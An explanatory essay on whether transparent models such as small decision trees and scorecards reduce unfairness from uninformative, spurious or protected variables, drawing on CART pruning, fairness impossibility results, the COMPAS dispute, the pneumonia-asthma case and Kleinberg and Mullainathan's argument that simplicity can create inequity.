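# Transparent and Black-Box Models in High-Stakes Decisions: Do Decision Trees Reduce Unfairness from Spurious Variables?

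## Decision trees, black boxes and variables that carry no information

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use predictive models to help decide whom to lend to, treat, detain or investigate. A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to records of past cases and that uses facts about a person to estimate something, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Researchers call a model transparent, or interpretable, if a person can read the whole rule and work out its result by hand. The usual example is a small decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The opposite is a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses that term both for models too complicated for anyone to follow and for models whose owners keep them secret.

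Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She missed one payment in the past year, her debts take 30 per cent of her income, and she has been in her job for fourteen months. The lender uses a decision tree with four questions. The first is whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. If so, the next is whether debts take more than 35 per cent of income, and if they don't, whether the applicant has held the same job for two years. If the applicant missed no payments, the only other question is whether the loan exceeds half a year's income. Her answers lead to a refusal. She can read the whole tree and see that it doesn't use her sex and that ten more months in her job would have changed the result.

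A second lender runs the same application through a boosted model, which adds up the outputs of 500 small trees built on forty variables. The model estimates a 37 per cent chance of default, and this lender refuses everyone above 30 per cent, so it refuses her too. But nobody can tell by reading the model whether her sex or postcode raised the estimate from below 30 per cent to 37.

Some researchers think transparency matters for fairness as well as for courtesy. A small tree uses only a few variables, so those that don't help predict repayment should drop out, and if race or gender stays in, people can see it and object. Critics reply that simple models discard useful information, that other variables act as proxies for the missing ones, or that the data are biased whatever model is used. Does replacing a black box with a small tree reduce the unfairness caused by variables that should not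 affect the decision?

### How CART grows a tree

The classic method for building a tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, describe the procedure in rpart, a free and widely used version of CART.

CART starts with all the past borrowers in one group and tries every yes-or-no question that the data allow. These include every possible cut-off for a number such as income and every way of sorting the categories of a variable such as region into two sets. CART chooses the question that best separates defaulters from repayers, applying the same criterion to gender as to income. It then splits the group by the answer and repeats the process in each of the two new groups.

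The "best" split is usually the one that reduces Gini impurity the most. If a share p of a group defaults, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes. It is zero when everyone in the group has the same outcome and peaks at 0.5 when half default.

Suppose 30 of 100 past borrowers defaulted. The impurity is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Of the 40 who had missed a payment, 24 defaulted (impurity 0.48), and of the 60 who had not, 6 did (impurity 0.18). The average impurity after splitting by missed payments, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.30, a gain of 0.12. If the same borrowers are split by gender instead, 16 of the 50 men and 14 of the 50 women defaulted, so the weighted impurity is 0.4192 and the gain is 0.0008, which is 1/150 of the gain from missed payments.

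(Why not simply count errors? Therneau and Atkinson give the reason. Suppose 80 per cent of a group belongs to one class, and a question divides it into a half that is entirely that class and a half that is 54 per cent that class. The best guess is the same in both halves, so the error count does not move, although the question has told us a great deal.)

The gain from gender is tiny but above zero, because impurity falls whenever the two halves differ at all, and in a real sample they nearly always do. A gap of 4 percentage points between two groups of fifty is well within chance, since the standard error is about 9 points. Even so, a tree that kept growing would split on gender once no better splits remained.

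CART limits the size of a tree in two ways. It stops splitting a group when the group is too small or no question improves it, and it prunes the tree using a penalty for size. Pruning minimises R(T) + α|T|, where R(T) is the share of borrowers that the tree T misclassifies, |T| is its number of leaves (end groups), and α is the penalty per leaf. In the example, a tree with no questions predicts repayment for everyone and gets 30 in 100 wrong. The missed-payments question cuts that to 22 and adds one leaf, so pruning keeps it as long as α is below 0.08. The gender question changes no prediction, because most men and most women repay. Pruning therefore removes it at any α above zero, unless questions further down reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty for the added leaves.

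The program chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the records into parts, typically ten, grows trees on nine of them, tests the trees on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Several values of α tend to do about equally well, so a common rule is to choose the simplest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

Therneau and Atkinson report that in simulations this pruning was very reliable at screening out pure noise variables. One of their examples uses a faulty digital display with seven lights, each correct 90 per cent of the time, and adds seventeen lights that go on and off at random. The pruned tree for guessing the digit, built from 200 readings, used six of the seven real lights and none of the random ones. In another example, paramedics' records on 168 cardiac arrest patients held fourteen variables, including sex and age, and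 the final tree for predicting revival used three: heart rhythm, response to defibrillation and response to drugs.

Results like these explain the hope that a tree will leave out irrelevant personal characteristics, although flaws in how CART chooses splits can cause it to include them. And nothing prevents a tree from using race when race is correlated with the outcome in the data. For example, Morgan (2014), in *Classification and Regression Tree Analysis*, used records of visits to Boston Medical Center for respiratory infections to predict whether the patient's doctor was a family medicine specialist. The tree's three variables were whether the patient was black, had private insurance, and was over 45.

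CART also picks each question for its immediate gain. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that CART does not optimise any measure of the whole tree, whereas newer programs search directly for the best small tree.

### Other models, and explanations of models

A decision tree is only one kind of transparent model. Another is the scorecard, which gives points for each fact, say two for a missed payment and one for heavy debts, and the lender refuses anyone who reaches three. An explainable boosting machine works similarly but is more flexible. It learns one curve per variable, plus surfaces for some pairs of variables, and adds up their values to produce a score (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019, *InterpretML*). Training cycles through the variables one at a time in very small steps, so that their order does not matter. Anyone can then plot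 the curve for age and see how much each age adds to or subtracts from the score.

People who praise simple models tend to conflate two benefits, leaving a variable out and letting a reader see how the model uses it. A pruned tree may leave gender out. An explainable boosting machine with gender among its inputs will normally have a term for gender, perhaps a nearly flat one, which a reader can inspect.

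Gradient-boosted trees are the standard black-box model. The method fits a small tree, then fits another to the errors that remain, and continues for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, write that boosting has long been the strongest benchmark in credit risk, while logistic regression (a weighted sum of the variables, converted to a probability) is still the reference for regulators and industry. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums. In their comparison, the best average results came from a newer kind of neural network, pretrained on large collections of mostly synthetic tables. It takes in the lender's past loans along with the new application and returns a prediction without being fitted to that lender, so there is no lender-specific rule to inspect.

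In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) propose a crude but handy way to compare these models, which is to count the parameters each needs to make one prediction. For a tree, they count every node, so the four-question tree above scores nine (four questions and five leaves). A logistic regression on forty variables scores 41. If we extend their count for forests to the boosted model, its 500 trees of fifteen nodes each score 7,500. Rudin's 2018 paper cites an old psychological finding that people can hold about seven things in mind at once, give or take two. The small tree is near that limit, and the boosted model is far above it.

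Lenders who use a black box often attach a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account of the model's behaviour produced after the model is built. This does not make the model transparent. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original everywhere would be the original, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation can also match the predictions but misdescribe how the model makes them. For example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be rearrested use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race, an explanation such as "high risk because black" could reproduce many of the predictions and still misdescribe the model. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake in 2016 about COMPAS, a secret commercial risk score that US courts use. Her objection is a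 good one against claims about how a model works. It has less force against the complaint that black defendants get higher scores, because a summary of the predictions is the right evidence for that.

### Uninformative, spurious and forbidden variables

Complaints that a model uses "irrelevant" characteristics mix up several different faults, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

A non-diagnostic variable adds no information about the true outcome once the relevant facts about a person are known. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, build this condition into their model of prediction, in which two people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Such a variable can still look informative by itself. Of the 100 borrowers in the earlier example, 22 men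 and 18 women might have missed payments. If 60 per cent of people with missed payments default and 10 per cent of the others do, regardless of gender, we would expect 16 defaults among the men and 14 among the women, as in the example. Gender then adds nothing to the payment record. Without that record, though, gender carries a little information, so whether a variable is non-diagnostic depends on what else the lender has recorded.

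A spurious variable is linked to the outcome in the training data, but the link comes from chance, biased records or temporary circumstances, and it fails for the true outcome or in later use. If a factory closed in one town during the year the data come from, that town's postcode will predict default, and it will keep raising residents' risk scores after the jobs return. If a bank's staff recorded late payments strictly in one district and overlooked them in another, the district will predict recorded late payments even if people in both places pay late equally often. Cross-validation protects well against chance links, which seldom reappear in the held-out data, but it doesn't protect against biased records because the held-out data contain the same bias.

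Some variables do predict the outcome, but law or ethics may exclude them. Suppose that, year after year, women defaulted less often than men with identical finances. Sex would be diagnostic, and any competent algorithm with access to it, including CART, would use it. A US lender still could not charge men more on that basis, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by sex, as it does by race. Characteristics on which the law restricts differential treatment are called protected attributes. Pruning cannot be expected to remove a protected attribute that is predictive, because pruning removes what fails to predict.

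Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not rule out discrimination either, because a model can still use proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about that attribute. Jo and colleagues give the standard example. In the United States, race is correlated with ZIP code and income, so a model that never receives race can still discriminate by it. A proxy may also be informative in its own right, as income is for repayment, which makes it hard to say how much of its effect is legitimate. Someone reading a decision tree can see that it splits on ZIP code, but not whether ZIP code is serving as a proxy for race.

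### Three measures of fairness, and why they conflict

Researchers judge whether one model is fairer than another by comparing numbers across groups. For example, the shortest possible tree, which refuses anyone who has missed a payment, could be applied to two groups of 100 applicants. As before, in both groups, 60 per cent of people with missed payments would default and 10 per cent of the others would, but Group A has more people with missed payments.

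| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Refused | 60, of whom 36 would default | 20, of whom 12 would default |
| Approved | 40, of whom 4 would default | 80, of whom 8 would default |
| Approval rate | 40% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 24 of 60 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| Actual risk if refused / if approved | 60% / 10% | 60% / 10% |

The selection-rate ratio, or disparate-impact ratio, divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the other's. Here it is 40/80, or 0.5. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces the measure to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Such comparisons have recently lost much of their legal importance in US lending. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau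 finalised a rule ending its use of disparate-impact analysis under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July 2026.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the bad outcome whom the model wrongly flags, here as likely defaulters. Among people who would have repaid, the tree refuses 40 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in group B. The tree is nevertheless perfectly calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in both groups.

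So a rule that anyone can read, with one informative variable and no mention of the group, does perfectly on one measure and badly on the other two. This is largely unavoidable, because the average of a calibrated score over a whole group must equal that group's true default rate, which is 40 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. Since the averages differ, the two groups' scores cannot have the same distribution, and their approval rates cannot be equal at every cut-off.

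Error rates run into a similar wall. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties them together in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's true default rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who default, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters the model misses. The right-hand side is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.40 for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.10 for group B. If p differs between groups but PPV is the same, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across groups unless the model makes no false positives.

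A lender could equalise the approval rates by approving 80 per cent of group A, but it would have to accept 40 of the 60 applicants with missed payments. If it picks them at random, 28 of the 80 people it approves in group A will default, against 8 of 80 in group B, so approval no longer indicates the same risk in both groups. The false positive rates also still differ, at 13 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B. Separate cut-offs for each group can equalise error rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but then two people with the same score can get different decisions.

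Smola and Smola (2026) prove the general version in *The Pokémon Theorem*. When true rates differ, a predictive but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: equal selection at every cut-off, equal error rates at every cut-off, and calibration.

The COMPAS dispute is a real example of this conflict. In the Florida data that ProPublica published, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova found that the data supported both claims, and showed that because the two groups' overall rates of reoffending differed, a score with the property Northpointe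 defended had to produce some imbalance in error rates between them.

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that calibrated scores can also be balanced between two groups, both among people who go on to have the bad outcome and among those who do not, only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. Their proof makes no assumption about how anyone computes the scores, so it applies to a four-question tree, a boosted model and a loan officer. Someone has to choose which measure matters for the decision at hand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive is someone detained who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold.

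## The case for transparent models in business, medicine and policy

If no score can satisfy every measure of fairness, one response is to insist on seeing the model before debating the measures. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, take this view of the risk scores that US courts use. They argue that whichever measure people favour, a rule's fairness is easier to debate when everyone can read the rule. They also regard openness as itself a kind of fairness, since people whose lives depend on an error-prone system should get an explanation they can check. They do not claim that readable rules will shrink the gaps between groups, and they found that a model using only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

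Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of transparent models, but others reach similar conclusions in different ways. Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher, helped develop explainable boosting machines, which can use dozens of variables as long as a reader can inspect the curve for each. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the decision scientist Konstantinos Katsikopoulos prefer rules short enough to apply from memory. *Fast-and-frugal decision trees for clinicians* (Katsikopoulos, Pereira and Keller, 2026) suggests adding up or ranking no more than about five variables. Rudin's models are often that short too, but she uses a lot of computation to find them.

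### Why an explanation of a black box is not enough

A lender or court could keep its black-box model and add a post-hoc explanation, but Rudin argues that any such explanation is wrong in some cases. Rudin points out that if it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of those cases.

This argument applies to explanations that claim to stand in for the whole model, but not to narrower statements. "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" can be exactly true of a black box, and the lender can check it by running the application again with that change. Rudin separately objects to such statements because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person. One applicant can easily pay off $1,000, while another would find it easier to borrow less.

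Rudin also worries about facts that the model never receives. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. She suspects that many don't know this. With a readable rule, they could see that the seriousness of the charge was missing and would have some idea how far to adjust the result.

### Why useless variables should drop out of a short rule

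Sam Kirshner, who teaches information systems at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), says in UNSW's *Decision trees, machine learning and AI for business analytics* that simple trees "automatically screen out useless variables". Kirshner lists this as a practical advantage for businesses and doesn't apply it to race or gender. The article also warns that trees are only as socially aware as the people who design them.

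Rudin's programs use a penalty like the one in CART's pruning. Each term in the rule counts as an extra λ of error, so the programs drop any term that reduces the error by less than λ. The penalty also limits the length of the rule. In the earlier example, a lender who approved everyone would be wrong about 30 borrowers in 100. At λ = 0.05, the best rule can add at most six terms to that policy, because seven would add a penalty of 0.35 and there is only 0.30 of error to remove.

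Credit scorecards also filter out variables with small weights, because points must be whole numbers. A logistic regression on the same 100 borrowers, taking one variable at a time, gives a missed payment a weight of 2.6 and being male a weight of 0.19. Jung, Concannon and colleagues propose a method called select, regress and round, which chooses a few variables, fits a regression and rounds the weights. Here it would give a missed payment three points and gender none. Rudin thinks rounding tends to produce inaccurate scorecards, so her program searches among whole numbers from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty for every variable with a nonzero score. It would also drop gender in this example.

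But both filters remove weak predictors, and a strong predictor can still be objectionable. One of Rudin's main examples is a three-rule model, built from Florida records, that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. Sex stayed in the model despite the penalty because it helped to predict arrest in those records. Readers can at least see that a 19-year-old man and a 19-year-old woman with the same clean record get different predictions. Rudin lists sex as an optional input.

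A medical example shows how hard it can be to tell whether a missing variable was useless. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, describe software for building fast-and-frugal trees, the format that Gigerenzer's school favours. At every question in such a tree, at least one answer leads straight to a decision. Their tree for heart disease asks three questions:

1. Does a scan of blood flow to the heart show a defect? If so, the patient is high-risk.
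2. If not, does the patient have any kind of chest pain? If so, the patient is low-risk.
3. If there is no pain, does an x-ray test colour any major vessels? If so, the patient is high-risk, and otherwise low-risk.

Sex does not appear in the tree. The logistic regression that Phillips and colleagues set beside it uses sex, chest pain, blood pressure and the vessel test, and in that model being male multiplies the odds of disease by about 4.6. Sex may add little once a doctor has the blood-flow scan, which the regression doesn't use, or the tree may leave out useful information. The example patient is a 65-year-old woman with a normal scan, atypical chest pain and one coloured vessel. The tree classifies her as low-risk at the second question, while the regression gives her a 70.7 per cent chance of heart disease.

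Gigerenzer's school argues that ignoring some information, as short rules do, often helps. A model with many variables can fit chance patterns in the old data and then predict less accurately for new people. Katsikopoulos and Canellas, in *Decoding human behavior with big data*, think this danger is greatest in social settings, where behaviour changes in ways no formula captures. They expect to have to give up transparency for accuracy only in stable conditions.

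### Pneumonia and asthma: a pattern only a reader could catch

In the 1990s, US researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One program produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Caruana worked on the project, and he and his colleagues described it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

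The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than other patients. Suppose that 15 per cent of patients with asthma would die with ordinary care but only 5 per cent die in intensive care, while 11 per cent of patients without asthma die. Any accurate program trained on these records will predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. If a hospital relied on the program and sent these patients home, their death rate would rise to 15 per cent or more.

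The most accurate model in the project was a neural network trained on the same patients. The researchers considered it too risky to use and chose a logistic regression instead. They knew about asthma by then and could have corrected for it, but they worried that the network might contain other patterns of this kind that nobody had found.

Caruana's group later fitted a model with one curve per variable to pneumonia records, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. This time, doctors could see the term and delete or redraw it.

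No pruning rule would have removed asthma, because it predicted survival in the training data and would have predicted it just as well in held-out data. Asthma was still a spurious variable, since its link with survival depended on a treatment that patients would have lost if hospitals had followed the model's advice. Recognising this took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma. The case therefore supports having people read models, but not the idea that short rules exclude spurious variables on their own.

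Rudin describes a neural network for x-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which refers to the type of machine, not the patient's lungs. She concedes that even an explanation attached to a black box would have revealed that mistake. The example is therefore weaker evidence against post-hoc explanations than against using a black box with no checks.

### COMPAS and Glenn Rodríguez: an error in one person's file

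Northpointe built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help courts and parole boards judge whether a person will offend again. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker, it draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire, including age, past crimes and circumstances such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. A formula combines the answers into subscales, such as history of violence, and adds these together with the person's current age and age at first arrest. The result becomes a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe keeps the formula's weights secret.

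Glenn Rodríguez was a prisoner at the Eastern Correctional Facility in upstate New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. In 2016 the parole board denied him parole because of a high COMPAS score, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Rodríguez found an error in one of the inputs to his score. But without knowing how COMPAS weighted its inputs, he couldn't show how much the error had changed the score, and he went back to the board the following year with the same faulty score.

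By contrast, under the lender's scorecard described earlier, an applicant gets two points for a missed payment and one for heavy debts, and the lender refuses her at three. If the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, she can show that her total should be one and that she should get the loan.

Complexity makes such errors more likely, even when a model is not secret. Rudin considers a form on which staff enter 1 per cent of the answers wrongly. With 137 answers, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75 per cent. For her three-rule model, which needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, it is 3 per cent. A single error matters more when there are only three answers, so the difference in how often decisions are wrong would be smaller than the difference in how often forms contain an error. Transparency does not prevent mistakes, however. Rudin, Wang and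 Coker mention an error in a transparent score that led to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail.

Rodríguez lost because COMPAS was secret, so he could not recalculate his score. Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently count as an interpretable model if Northpointe published it, since its documentation describes little more than a weighted sum. Publication would have let him check the score without replacing COMPAS with a small decision tree. His case is therefore strong evidence for disclosure, but much weaker evidence for preferring simple models to complicated ones that anyone may inspect.

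Courts have tolerated the secrecy. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after a report to the judge included a high COMPAS score. He appealed, arguing that he could not inspect or challenge the method. As Katsikopoulos and Canellas recount, the state's Supreme Court ruled that courts could use COMPAS "if used properly", without defining "properly". It also held that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score, which leads Katsikopoulos and Canellas to question the score's purpose. In New York, Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) reports, Fordham University law professor Martha Rayner was still objecting to the parole board's reliance on COMPAS seven years after it denied Rodríguez parole.

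Human judgement can be as opaque as a black-box model, and a short rule can sometimes reveal how it works. Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe a study of several hundred bail hearings in two London courts. The magistrates had more than twenty facts about each defendant, including age, race and gender, and said they weighed everything the law required. A rule with three questions predicted 89 per cent of their decisions, compared with 79 per cent for formulas that weighted 25 facts. One such rule was to oppose bail unless the prosecution had agreed to it and neither the police nor an earlier court had imposed conditions. Katsikopoulos and Canellas interpret this as self-protection, because a magistrate who follows the police and the prosecution is hard to blame if something goes wrong. The rule does not mention race or gender, though the police and prosecutors may have considered them before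 the magistrates did.

### What if the transparent model predicts less well?

Rudin mostly denies that transparency reduces accuracy. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she argues that data on loans, crime and many health problems are too noisy to support a complicated model. Two people with identical records often have different outcomes, so many models predict about equally well. Rudin calls these good models the Rashomon set and reasons that if the set is large, some of them will be simple.

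This matters for fairness because a variable that is important in one good model may be unnecessary in another. A lender that objects to the role of gender or postcode in its current model could search the Rashomon set for a model that doesn't rely on it. Rudin says that the set often contains models that meet a fairness constraint. But that depends on the size of the set, and noise does not guarantee that the set will include a fair model.

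Her confidence in simple models comes partly from a project on New York's power grid with the utility Con Edison. She first tried a black box, but its repair suggestions made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could read them and point out mistakes in both the models and the data. The simple models ended up more accurate than the black boxes. This is a participant's account of one project, but it shows how transparency could improve accuracy if experts take the time to read the model and analysts act on their feedback.

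*Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions* offers businesses a compromise between transparent and black-box models. It applies fast-and-frugal trees to short-term loans in the UK, then builds new readable models using information extracted from neural networks. The new models predict significantly better than the original trees, so the original trees lacked some useful information.

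Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend transparency in medicine even if it reduces accuracy. They are responding to the philosopher Alex John London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether anyone understands it. Hatherley and colleagues accept this as an argument against banning black boxes. But they reply that a more accurate prediction helps a patient only if a doctor responds to it well, and they cite research in which experts rejected accurate algorithms, especially ones they found opaque.

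Suppose doctors alone are right 75 per cent of the time, a black box 90 per cent and a transparent model 85 per cent. If doctors always follow the transparent model but follow the black box in only half of cases, chosen at random, they will be right 85 per cent of the time with the transparent model and 82.5 per cent with the black box. They will do better with the black box if they follow it in more than two-thirds of cases. The case for transparent models therefore depends on how much more willing doctors are to use a model they can read, and on whether they override models wisely. Hatherley and colleagues also note that some doctors want software only to point out a suspicious area, and that these doctors may care more about why it chose that area than about its overall accuracy.

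Some advocates would require transparent models by law where they perform as well as black boxes. Rudin proposed in 2018 that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. In November 2026, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril similarly suggested that legislators could oblige operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform equally well (quoted in Guillaud, 2026, *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*). Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin makes the same complaint about COMPAS. There is also a practical difficulty, because a seller who doesn't look for a transparent alternative won't find one that performs equally well. Rudin's milder proposal addresses this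 by requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

### The factual claims behind the case

The case depends on several claims that evidence can test:

1. Methods for building short rules leave out variables that carry no information about the outcome, even when the data are limited and many variables are available.
2. Race and gender are among those variables once a model has the relevant facts about a person, and other variables do not take over their role when they are gone.
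3. Transparent models predict about as well as black boxes in lending, medicine and criminal justice.
4. People who can read a model notice unfair variables and wrong entries, and they correct them without making the decisions worse.
5. Short rules produce smaller gaps between groups than the black boxes they replace. Rudin, Wang and Coker can do without this claim, because they value openness for its own sake, but anyone who expects decision trees to reduce unequal treatment needs it.

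## The case that simple models make inequality worse

A short rule ignores some relevant differences between people, and the strongest members of a disadvantaged group may lose the most as a result. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) use this idea to argue against the hope that short rules narrow the gaps between groups. They prove that for any simple rule, under a precise definition of "simple", some more complex rule selects better-qualified people and also selects more people from the disadvantaged group.

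Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays to simplify its ranking. Applicants from poorly funded schools who write excellent essays can no longer benefit from them. If applicants from these schools write fewer strong essays on average, the college also has a reason to rank all of them lower, because their background now helps predict the quality of the unread essays.

### The model

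Each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features, x, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f(x) gives the applicant's true merit, which can be whatever the decision-maker wants more of, such as the chance of repaying a loan. Merit depends only on the features, so two applicants with the same features have the same merit even if they belong to different groups.

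Disadvantage means that the better features are rarer in D. If μ(x, A) is the share of the population that belongs to A and has features x, then whenever f(x) > f(x′),

μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D)

In other words, the ratio of A to D rises with every step up in merit.

A simplified rule sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same score, the average merit of the people in it. A cell is a cube if it fixes some features and leaves the rest open. Every leaf of a decision tree is a cube. In the four-question loan tree, the refused woman's leaf fixes her answers on missed payments, debts and time in her job, and leaves her savings, sex and everything else open. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule simple if all its cells are cubes and at least one cell mixes people of different merit.

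The decision-maker then fills a fixed number of places from the highest-scoring cell down, drawing lots in the last cell if there isn't room for everyone. Efficiency is the average merit of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from D. One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for some number of places.

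### Every simple rule has a better alternative

The first theorem is that every simple rule can be strictly improved.

Suppose a college has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and D, and only the essay matters. A strong essay is worth 10 and a weak one 4. Group A has 50 strong and 50 weak essays, and group D has 20 strong and 80 weak. If the college ignores essays, all 200 applicants are in one cell with an average score of 6.1. The college fills its 100 places by lottery, so about half the people it admits come from D.

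If the college now puts D's 20 applicants with strong essays in their own cell, it admits those 20 first and draws lots among the other 180 for the remaining 80 places. About 36 of those places also go to D. D's share rises to 56 per cent and the average merit to 6.53.

The proof generalises this move. Suppose a cell mixes people of different merit and includes both groups. Because it is a cube, every combination of features in it occurs in both groups, so some of the best people in the cell belong to D. Move a small fraction of them into a new cell. Their merit is above the old cell's average, so they go further up the queue, and both efficiency and equity rise. (The fraction has to be small because removing too many strong people could push the rest of the cell below the next one and reorder the queue.)

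The harder case is a rule that already uses group membership, so that each mixed cell contains people from only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the disadvantage condition to show that some combination of features must then receive a higher score in group A than in group D. If the true merit of people with those features is above both scores, the better rule moves some of those in D up. If it is below both, the better rule moves some of those in A down. If it is between them, the better rule puts a few people from each group into a shared cell.

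### Why leaving out a fact makes group membership useful

Under the second theorem, splitting a rule's cells by group always raises efficiency and lowers equity if the rule ignores group membership and puts people of different merit in the same cell.

In the example, the split gives A a score of 7 and D a score of 5.2. A college that cares only about merit would therefore fill all 100 places from group A, which raises the average from 6.1 to 7. It would reject an applicant from D with a strong essay, worth 10, and admit an applicant from A with a weak one, worth 4. If the college had read the essays, the split would have changed nothing, because a strong essay is worth 10 in either group.

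The proof uses the fact that the disadvantage condition holds inside each cell as well as in the whole population. In any mixed cell, the members of A are therefore better on average than the members of D, so splitting the cell by group moves A's members up the queue and D's members down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to stereotyping, in which people lump distinguishable individuals together and judge them by the average.

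They also show that a strict limit on the number of variables can make group membership more useful to a decision-maker than a real qualification. Suppose there are three qualifications, and a person is a good choice if they have at least two. Members of group A have each qualification with a probability of 90 per cent, and members of group D with a probability of 10 per cent. If a decision-maker must select half the population using only one fact, 91 per cent of those selected would be good choices if selection were based on the first qualification, compared with 97 per cent if everyone in group A were selected. CART would also split by group first, because this cuts the Gini impurity from 0.50 to 0.05, while splitting by the qualification cuts it only to 0.16.

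This is a serious problem for the idea that short trees drop irrelevant characteristics, but it arises only when the gap between the groups is very large. With probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, a single qualification is already slightly more accurate than group membership (79.0 per cent against 78.4). A slightly longer tree also removes the problem. With five questions and six leaves, it can check whether someone has at least two of the three qualifications, and so classify everyone correctly without using group membership.

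### The better rule is not an ordinary complex model

It would be easy to conclude from the first theorem that a boosted model must be fairer than a small tree. The essay example shows why that doesn't follow:

| How the college fills 100 places | Average merit | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots | 6.1 | 50% |
| Ignores essays but uses group membership | 7.0 | 0% |
| Admits D's strong essays first, then draws lots | 6.53 | 56% |
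| Ranks by essay and draws lots among equals | 8.2 | 38% |
| Ranks by essay and favours D among equals | 8.2 | 50% |

The fourth row shows an ordinary accurate model, which ranks people by their true score and ignores their group. It selects much better applicants than the one-cell rule but takes far fewer of them from D. Favouring D among applicants with equal scores brings D's share back to half, but only at this number of places. With 70 places, it would fall to 29 per cent. Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same pattern in their own example and acknowledge that it fits the intuition that simpler rules are fairer. They call the intuition misleading because a third rule beats the simple one on both measures.

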